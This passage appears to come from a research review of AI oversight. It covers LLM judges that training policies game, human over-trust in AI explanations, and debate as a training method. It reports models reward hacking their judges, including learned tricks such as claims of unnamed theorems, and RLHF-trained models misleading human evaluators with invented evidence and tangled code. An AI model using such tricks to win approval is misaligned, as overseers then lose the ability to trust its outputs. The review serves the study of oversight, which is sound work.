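3. The program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same problem, and training makes the model more likely to write the accepted one.

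After two rounds of training, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 new problems against the known solutions, which neither the judge nor the training had used. The share of answers the judge passed had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. The pattern was the same when training was extended to five rounds.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou had turned off the model's reasoning mode and asked for a short answer in a fixed format. When the Qwen3 models could reason at length, they started at 76 to 88 per cent. Suppressing the reasoning made the policy err often without changing the problems, but it also means the main result was measured on a model performing below its ability.

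The judge was also unreliable before training. It accepted 72 per cent of answers though only 21 per cent were right, a gap of 51 points, and training on its verdicts widened the gap to 74 points. A control run suggests that the verdicts caused the increase. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 points.

All of this evidence comes from one author and from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the effect didn't appear in every run. When Gemma 3 12B graded itself, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

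### Plausibility and correctness

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference solution rates how plausible an answer looks. Many wrong answers look plausible, and training on the judge's approval makes the policy more likely to produce them.

The best evidence that the policy learned to write plausible answers is that other models also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57 per cent of them, up from 48, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 per cent, up from 76. Neither model was used in the training, so the policy hadn't just found a quirk of its own judge. The wrong answers that its judge accepted were also shorter than before and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. Other judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) found that such mistakes made up 60 to 65 per cent of the errors of its three best small judges.

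The judge also failed for a more mundane reason. It was instructed to solve the problem independently, but its reply was limited to 256 tokens and gave the score before the explanation, so it had little chance to work out the answer first. Its verdict was in effect a raw score, which makes the main result better evidence against raw scores than against scores that follow written reasoning.

### How large the gap can get

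The judge's pass rate combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

In one of the three runs, the judge ended up accepting about 96.5 per cent of right answers and 90.6 per cent of wrong ones. With accuracy at 0.20, the pass rate is 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.92, which leaves a gap of 0.72. The average over the three runs was 0.74. Since a pass rate can't exceed 1,

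pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap therefore couldn't have been larger than 0.80, and training took it more than nine tenths of the way there.

The bound, which Zhou presents as a falsifiable prediction, would hold for any judge as long as training doesn't lower accuracy. It limits how large the gap can be but is no evidence about why a gap appears. A small gap also doesn't mean that the judge can be relied on to find wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B could reason, its accuracy was 0.84, the limit fell to 0.16 and the gap after training was 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

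### Remedies that failed

A stronger judge, Qwen3-14B, still accepted 77 per cent of the trained policy's wrong answers. The original judge, when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems, compared with 89 per cent under the usual prompt.

Zhou also combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did. This ensemble still accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers on average and 55 per cent in the most favourable run. In that run, the judges individually accepted 90.6, 56.8 and 91.8 per cent, so the ensemble did hardly better than its strictest member. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted only 47 per cent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same weakness in a different task, judging whether one sentence follows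 from another. Its nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to about two independent ones.

Training against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41 to 73 per cent and did not improve accuracy.

### Solving the problem first

One change that did work was Zhou's requirement that the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, down from 72 per cent with the recompute prompt, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding that answer worked equally well on the full test set, where the judge still accepted 97 per cent of right answers. As a training reward, the hidden-answer version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy didn't become more accurate.

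The reason it works is simple. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it happens to make the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so the limit is 7 per cent. The recompute prompt's 72 per cent is far above that limit, so the judge wasn't solving the problems independently under that prompt.

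Zhou concludes that the judge's independence from the answer matters, not its capability. In this experiment the two are hard to separate. The same model gets about 20 per cent right when it must answer without reasoning, so a judge that gets 93 per cent right must have had room to reason. Some of the improvement may come from that extra computation. The judge was also far better at the task than the policy. Solving the problem first amounts to writing a reference solution, and a developer with a model that is right 93 per cent of the time could use its answers directly. The method is still useful for training a cheaper model, but that is an easier case for oversight.

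### When the judge can't solve it

Sketching a solution before judging helps less when the judge's own solutions are worse. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let judges choose the best. When the same small model was the judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.59. Making it sketch its own solution first widened the gap to 0.64, because its solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

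On medical images, solving the question first can make a model worse at checking its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about scans and then check those answers. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79 per cent of the time. On one dataset, accepting answers that matched this second attempt raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 68 to 95 per cent. The same model produced and checked each answer, using the same image and abilities, whereas the arithmetic judge could reason and its policy couldn't.

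A more specific check worked better. The model identified a visible difference that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, and a fresh copy of the model, which saw neither answer, reported what the image showed. The original answer was accepted or rejected on the basis of that report. On average, the models accepted 40 per cent of wrong answers this way, compared with 59 per cent for the best competing method. Their balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, was still only 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

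Solving first also fails if the solver is the model in training, because the model can then earn reward just by agreeing with itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for matching its own most common answer, and accuracy eventually collapsed as its answers became more consistent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that even when a model doesn't exploit the reward this way, this kind of training tends to lock in whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong.

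### Critiques written after seeing the answer

A critic that reads a plausible answer before writing its critique may be swayed by it too. Zhou didn't test this, but Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied judges that reasoned in writing about what AI agents had done on websites and computers. In one case, a user wanted the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent put the first search result in the basket without comparing prices. The judge wrote a justification and approved the agent's work.

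On a set of web tasks, a judge that gave only a verdict caught 44 per cent of failures, and writing out its reasoning first raised that only to 47 per cent. When the judge first described good performance, seeing only the task and the opening screen, it caught 71 per cent. This step adapts the method of solving a problem before judging answers to it, for tasks with no single right answer. It also made the judge stricter with successful attempts, accepting 84 per cent of them instead of 90. Stronger models needed the step less. Across web and desktop tasks, GPT-5 caught 78 per cent of failures without it and 87 per cent with it.

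So a critique can have the same fault. Checking it still catches false complaints, but a critic biased towards approval will mostly fail by not mentioning real flaws. If a critic saw the answer first, a review that reports no flaws deserves no more trust than a high score from the same model.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to reduce the number of unreported errors by using two components. One proposes as many specific errors as it can, and the other checks whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Neither component needs a reference answer. The approach depends on the second component, which also sees the full solution and could be swayed by it, though it has a much narrower question to answer.

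### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Developers would prefer to find a judge's weaknesses before training. A list of wrong answers that the judge accepts isn't enough, because the policy may never write some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore calculated the exposure of each weakness:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

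One study examined 14 known patterns that fool judges, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. In one run, 2.13 per cent of the policy's answers contained a boast about advanced algorithms, and the judge accepted 61 per cent of these. Another 0.59 per cent contained a claim that unnamed theorems proved the answer, and the judge accepted 90 per cent of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per step, is about 3.3 for the boast and 1.4 for the theorem claim. The policy exploited the boast first, although the judge accepted the theorem claim at a higher rate.

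In the main experiment, the policy exploited a weakness in 12 of 36 runs, and the first weakness it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that weakness in only 6 of the 12. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3 per cent accuracy in only one of three.

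Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compared eight answers to the same problem and rewarded each relative to the group. When most honest attempts fail, an answer that tricks the judge scores well above the rest of its group. Each success on a hard problem therefore changed the policy about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem. Zhou's low-accuracy policy was vulnerable for a related reason, since most of its answers were wrong.

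These judges accepted nonsense even though they had the reference answer, which is a cruder failure than mistaking plausibility for correctness. The patterns appeared naturally in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few to matter, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy, a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce them. Their results show which weakness a policy will exploit first once it already writes such patterns fairly often, but not how often the problem would arise without that fine-tuning.

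Predicting when exploitation takes over is harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that, in coding tasks, a policy that cheated more before training could take longer to reach the takeover point, where it cheated in half its outputs. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also changed the timing. A simulator trained on a small model's training runs predicted the median takeover point for a larger model with a relative error of 11.3 per cent. However, the simulator needs a detector that can recognise the cheating.

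A developer has no list of patterns to count for plausible wrong answers. Zhou suggests a risk score, the policy's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training, and reports that it ranks settings by risk. It doesn't rank the four sizes of Qwen3 correctly, since the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, but the second-largest gap after training, 0.62. Calculating the score also requires correct answers for a sample of problems, which a developer would have for school arithmetic but perhaps not for the work that most needs a judge.

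## People checking AI answers with scores, explanations or arguments on both sides

In many systems, a person makes the final decision on whether to accept an AI's answer. An explanation shown with the answer may help them decide, or it may only make the answer sound right. False trust means accepting a wrong AI answer because of the material shown with it. The 2022 summarisation study didn't compare critiques with scores alone. Some later experiments compare written text with scores, but they mostly test explanations of an AI's answer, not critiques of it.

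### Agreement and recovery

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether an explanation gave people information or only confidence. To separate the two, researchers measure agreement, which is how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right, and recovery, which is how often they get past the AI's answer when it is wrong. In a yes/no check, recovery means rejecting the wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, it also means picking the right one. If the AI is right in a share a of cases,

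accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery

Suppose a developer reviews 100 AI-written programs, of which 80 work. Without explanations, she accepts 70 per cent of the working programs and rejects half of the broken ones, so she judges 56 + 10 = 66 correctly. With a fluent explanation beside each program, she accepts 90 per cent of the working ones but rejects only 20 per cent of the broken ones, so she judges 72 + 4 = 76 correctly. Her accuracy rises by 10 points, but she accepts 16 broken programs instead of 10. If only 40 of the 100 programs had worked, then at the same rates the explanations would have lowered her accuracy from 58 to 48 per cent.

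These explanations made the person checking the answers more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. An informative explanation should raise either agreement or recovery without lowering the other. Recovery should count for more if her verdicts were used as a training reward.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

The strongest result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question came with ChatGPT-5's answer, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Students earned money for each question they got right. The four groups of 20 students differed in what they saw beside the answer.

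| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised both agreement and recovery, so they seem to have given the students information. A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60 per cent, and only the group with these explanations did better than that. The probabilities did not improve accuracy, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

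The effect on accuracy was large. If you picked one student from this group and one from another group at random, the first student's chance of scoring higher exceeded the second's by 70 to 74 percentage points. The evidence on recovery, meaning reaching the right answer when the AI was wrong, is thinner because it rests on the same four wrong answers. Students recovered 38 times out of 80 with ChatGPT-5's explanations and 22 times out of 80 with the answer alone, so even with the best support they failed more than half the time. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error.

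The same comparison of explanations and scores gave a different result on visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. Cohen and colleagues gave ten of these puzzles to 100 students in five groups, and the AI's answers were again right on six of the ten. Students without AI help were right 24.6 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy to between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and adding explanations or scores to the answer made no significant difference.

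People shown probabilities did best on this task, with 60.5 per cent accuracy and 37.5 per cent recovery. Those shown written explanations had the lowest recovery, at 16.2 per cent, although their agreement was high at 84.2 per cent. The explanations may have made people confident without informing them, but the differences in recovery fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups are also hard to compare because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the explanations and a specialised network called DCNet supplied the probabilities, so the two groups could see different puzzles.

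A smaller experiment with 27 students more clearly separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The students solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either written or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

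Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped on one task and not the other. People can easily compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, but they have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Another possible reason is that DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, which can help a person see that the answer is doubtful, while ChatGPT-5's probabilities were often extreme even when it was wrong.

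Another possible reason, which may matter more, is that the prompts differed, as the paper's appendix shows. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the law questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option and showed students the result unedited. The successful explanations therefore probably covered the rival answers too, so a student who doubted the AI's choice could weigh it against what the AI said about the others. We can't tell from these experiments how much this helped, because the task, the model and the prompt all differed between them.

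### Arguments for one side or both

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly tested two-sided explanations on problems that people mostly couldn't solve. They showed 125 people with a secondary education eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

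Five groups of 25 people saw the answer, and one of them saw nothing else. A second group also saw R1's full reasoning trace (the working it writes out before answering), a third saw a summary of that trace, and a fourth saw an explanation, written afterwards by another model, of why the answer was right. The fifth saw reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
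|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Reasons it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues use "false trust" for the figures in the last column, but those figures don't isolate the effect of an explanation. They are highest for the group that saw no explanation, and they can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of all accepted answers. The change in how often people accept wrong answers is a better measure of false trust as defined here.

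By that measure, the results are less alarming than the paper's conclusion that traces, summaries and after-the-fact explanations can all hinder the detection of wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points. The trace made almost no difference, and people who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer. The paper also claims that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was just as large with the full trace. People who read the trace accepted more answers of both kinds than people who read the two-sided explanation.

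The best-supported finding is that people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw only reasons in its favour than when they saw reasons on both sides. Their odds of accepting it were 1.73 times as high (95 per cent interval 1.11 to 2.70). Even this finding is not secure, because a simpler comparison of the two rates was consistent with no difference. People who saw both sides also judged answers more accurately than people who saw no explanation. They accepted wrong answers less often than people who saw the trace or the summary, but those differences could be due to chance.

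It's also unclear whether people benefited from the content of the opposing arguments. In the paper's sample problem, R1's answer to an integral is right, and the case against it is that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule or got a sign wrong, but the solution contains no such mistakes. A model could raise such doubts about almost any answer, much as the models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* criticised every valid report. But if the two-sided explanation had only made people cautious, they should also have accepted fewer right answers than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted 7 points more.

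People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the two-sided explanation and 57 per cent for the trace, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards. People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent). An incoherent trace may be a sign that the answer is wrong, and a tidier explanation would hide that sign.

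Which format worked better depended on whether participants said they could solve the problem themselves. Among problems they said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone and 56.7 per cent with arguments on both sides. Among problems they said they could solve at once, it was 80.0 per cent with the answer alone and 61.5 per cent with both sides. The second group contained few judgements, so the drop may be noise, but spurious objections could plausibly lead a competent person to abandon a correct verdict.

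### The reasoning errors that people miss

If people are to check an explanation, they have to notice when it is faulty. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured this with 800 people. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its moral verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had planted one of three errors:

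- In an omission, they removed a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- In a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- In a hallucination, they added a detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with a hallucination, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound chains, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses.

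Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details, because the reader has to know what the text should have included. An explanation of the session function could truthfully say that the loop visits the list and removes expired sessions but leave out that each removal shifts the later entries, so a developer could verify every statement and still accept the bug.

Omissions also had the worst consequences. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. In 27.5 per cent of the omission cases, the person missed the error and reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other errors. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the unedited reasoning of six models, omissions were the most common error, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of reasoning chains.

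Some of these omissions may be harmless, because people often leave obvious steps out of arguments. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have filled in a missing step without considering it an error. Moral questions also lack agreed answers, so these detection rates may not apply to code or mathematics.

People judged the reasoning partly by whether they liked its conclusion. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 4 per cent of people reported an error in sound reasoning and 31 per cent in reasoning with an omission. When the verdict went against the label, the figures were 27 and 48 per cent. Detection looks better for wrong verdicts, but the rise comes with at least as large a rise in errors reported where the researchers had planted none. (A reader might fairly object that reasoning which leads to the wrong verdict must have something wrong with it.)

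Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4 per cent of reasoning chains with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5 per cent of chains with words such as "definitely". These rates appear to include chains without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Tone had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the system, so asking about trust wouldn't have revealed the change.

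Asking a second model to look specifically for omissions catches more of them but also raises more false alarms. Six models were also worse at detecting omissions than the other errors. With a general prompt, they detected 31 per cent of omissions. A prompt that described the types of error raised this to 79 per cent, with false alarms on 20 per cent of the sound chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90 per cent and false alarms to 50 per cent.

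People can overlook a mismatch between an AI's reasoning and its conclusion. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions. They put an error in the conclusions of seven answers but left the preceding reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have caught the error by checking whether the conclusion followed. The estimated chance of rejecting a wrong answer was 25 per cent for short text, 54 per cent for medium-length text and 31 per cent for long text.

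Friedman and colleagues see a possible advantage for medium-length explanations, which would make sense if short ones leave out too much and long ones tire the reader. But each question appeared with an explanation of only one length, and each length had only two or three wrong answers, so the wrong answers with medium-length explanations may have been easier to catch anyway. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a range of 36 to 71 per cent for the medium length.

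### Whether the reader can verify the explanation

The effect of an explanation may depend on whether the reader can verify it and whether it argues for one side, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Students could check each claim about an LSAT option against the question, and they probably read about all the options. Both agreement and recovery rose. On the entrance exam problems, few people could verify the mathematics. A one-sided argument made them accept more answers, both right and wrong, and an opposing argument reduced that effect. This interpretation is untested, because no experiment varied both features while holding the task and the model constant.

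An explanation of a prediction about an individual gives the reader almost nothing to verify. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Readers could check whether the explanation described the profile correctly, but not whether a student with those study habits would fail.

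The explanations made people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often, whether these were right or wrong, and had no detectable effect on people's accuracy. Making the explanations more persuasive didn't help either. According to exploratory analyses by Marusich and colleagues, the added persuasiveness may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4o was right only about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, so relying on it more did harm as well as good.

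One way to avoid one-sided arguments is to give people evidence without a verdict. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. But sources help only people who read them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect linked evidence.

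The most realistic test of showing people evidence without a verdict comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The majority view of several people working without it was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

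The confidence score was most useful for deciding which sentences people should check. On the 280 sentences where it was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and unaided people 71.3 per cent. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Cohen and colleagues found a similar benefit in the puzzle data, where accepting DCNet's answer when its top probability was clearly ahead, and the student's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5 per cent. Students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves scored 60.5 per cent.

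Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of showing the AI fact-checker's work to the people who rated the 280 hard sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy was 91.3 per cent, which implies that people got about 85 per cent of the hard sentences right. A confidence score can therefore direct people to doubtful answers, but it can also mislead them if they see it while judging.

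As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and displays that included the AI's opinion made them less accurate. A developer who tested an assistant only on new raters would have missed this.

Evidence can also be one-sided even when it doesn't include a verdict. In the DeepMind system, the AI chose which quotations to show. If it left out a source that contradicted the sentence, a person could reach the wrong conclusion even though every quotation was accurate. The people in the study had some protection because they could do their own searches, as code reviewers can run their own tests. But a rater who relies on the quotations alone would have to spot an omission, the kind of error that people in *Critical or Compliant?* were least likely to notice.

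## Debate and prover-verifier games: training arguments that people can check

In the studies of human judgement, most of the explanations came from models that nobody had trained to convince the people reading them. A developer who rewards a model for people's approval trains it to convince them, even if the aim was only to get better answers. Debate and prover-verifier games are training methods meant to reward true arguments more than false ones.

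### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs.

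The rewards approximated human judgement. For the passages, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of such arguments and another on general chat preferences. For the programs, the researchers had noticed that people usually check code with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each argument, with access to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

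| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the first reward, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors weren't due to carelessness.

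The trained models' wrong answers had become more convincing. On the passages, the model made its invented evidence more believable and stopped contradicting itself. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on tests. One wrong program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set. It was easier to read and failed the evaluator's first test. A probing method that detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly was little better than guessing on these programs.

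These models are small and old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward was also a deliberately weak set of tests, so that result shows what happens when a reward checks code the way people tend to, but not how often learned rewards do this. Still, the reward does seem to be at fault, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

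### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions that a judge can't answer alone. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Two copies of a model take opposite answers to a question.
2. Each argues for its answer and replies to the other over several rounds.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
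4. The winner gains reward at the loser's expense, and training makes both better at winning.

One debater might say that the session function removes every expired session. The other replies that it misses the second of two adjacent expired sessions. If the first debater insists that the loop visits every entry, the other can name a list of two sessions for which that is false. The judge then only has to run the function on that list. Debate is meant to make a liar eventually defend a claim small enough for the judge to check.

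Debate might let a weak judge settle hard questions, as a board game illustrates. Suppose each turn offers 20 possible moves, and one debater claims that White can force a win within ten turns, counting both players' turns. Checking every line of play would mean examining 20^10 lines, or about ten trillion. In a debate, that debater plays White, the opponent plays Black, and the judge follows one game of ten moves to see who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins only if the claim is true.

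In complexity theory, the corresponding class is PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the result that a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching debaters with unlimited computing power. If one persuader hands over a proof instead, the same judge can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Theorists believe NP is a much smaller class. The paper also finds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate. These results assume perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake about the final claim.

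### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, a problem that arises when the debaters aren't perfect. A dishonest debater can break an argument into many steps, one of them false, so that neither side can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime because no number from 2 to 30 divides it, none from 31 to 60 does, and none from 61 to 89 does. These ranges are enough because a number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root. Only the third claim is false, and an opponent with a calculator soon finds 83. If the number is instead hundreds of digits long and suitably chosen, a computer can still quickly show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its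 factors in a reasonable time. The opponent then knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which, like a discriminator that detects a flaw but can't state it. More honesty or a better writing style wouldn't help.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting an argument whenever the opponent says it contains a hidden error, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

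Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose that the prover makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent probability of being true. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is mistaken, because it doesn't know where the error is either. Together the probabilities imply one false claim on average, which is enough to reject the argument. If all ten claims are true and the prover can defend them, it can earn reward by proving one that the estimator doubts.

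The method works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences between probabilities. If an argument needs 1,000 independent claims to be true, and each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the whole argument has a 37 per cent chance of being sound. At 99.99 per cent each, the chance is 90 per cent. An estimator is unlikely to be able to tell 99.9 from 99.99 per cent, so an honest prover needs an argument that still holds when the estimates are slightly off, and some true claims may not have one.

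The method hasn't yet worked in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on reading questions. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, the prover barely changed, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation, since the models were small and the debates shallow. They never tested hidden flaws, because the models failed before that stage.

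### Debate against a single persuader

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer are usually in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

In the two best-known comparisons, both from 2024, the result depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Both human and model judges answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made them more accurate still. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by quoting evidence. Kenton and colleagues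 at Google DeepMind used only models as judges, and included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full. On these problems, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer without help.

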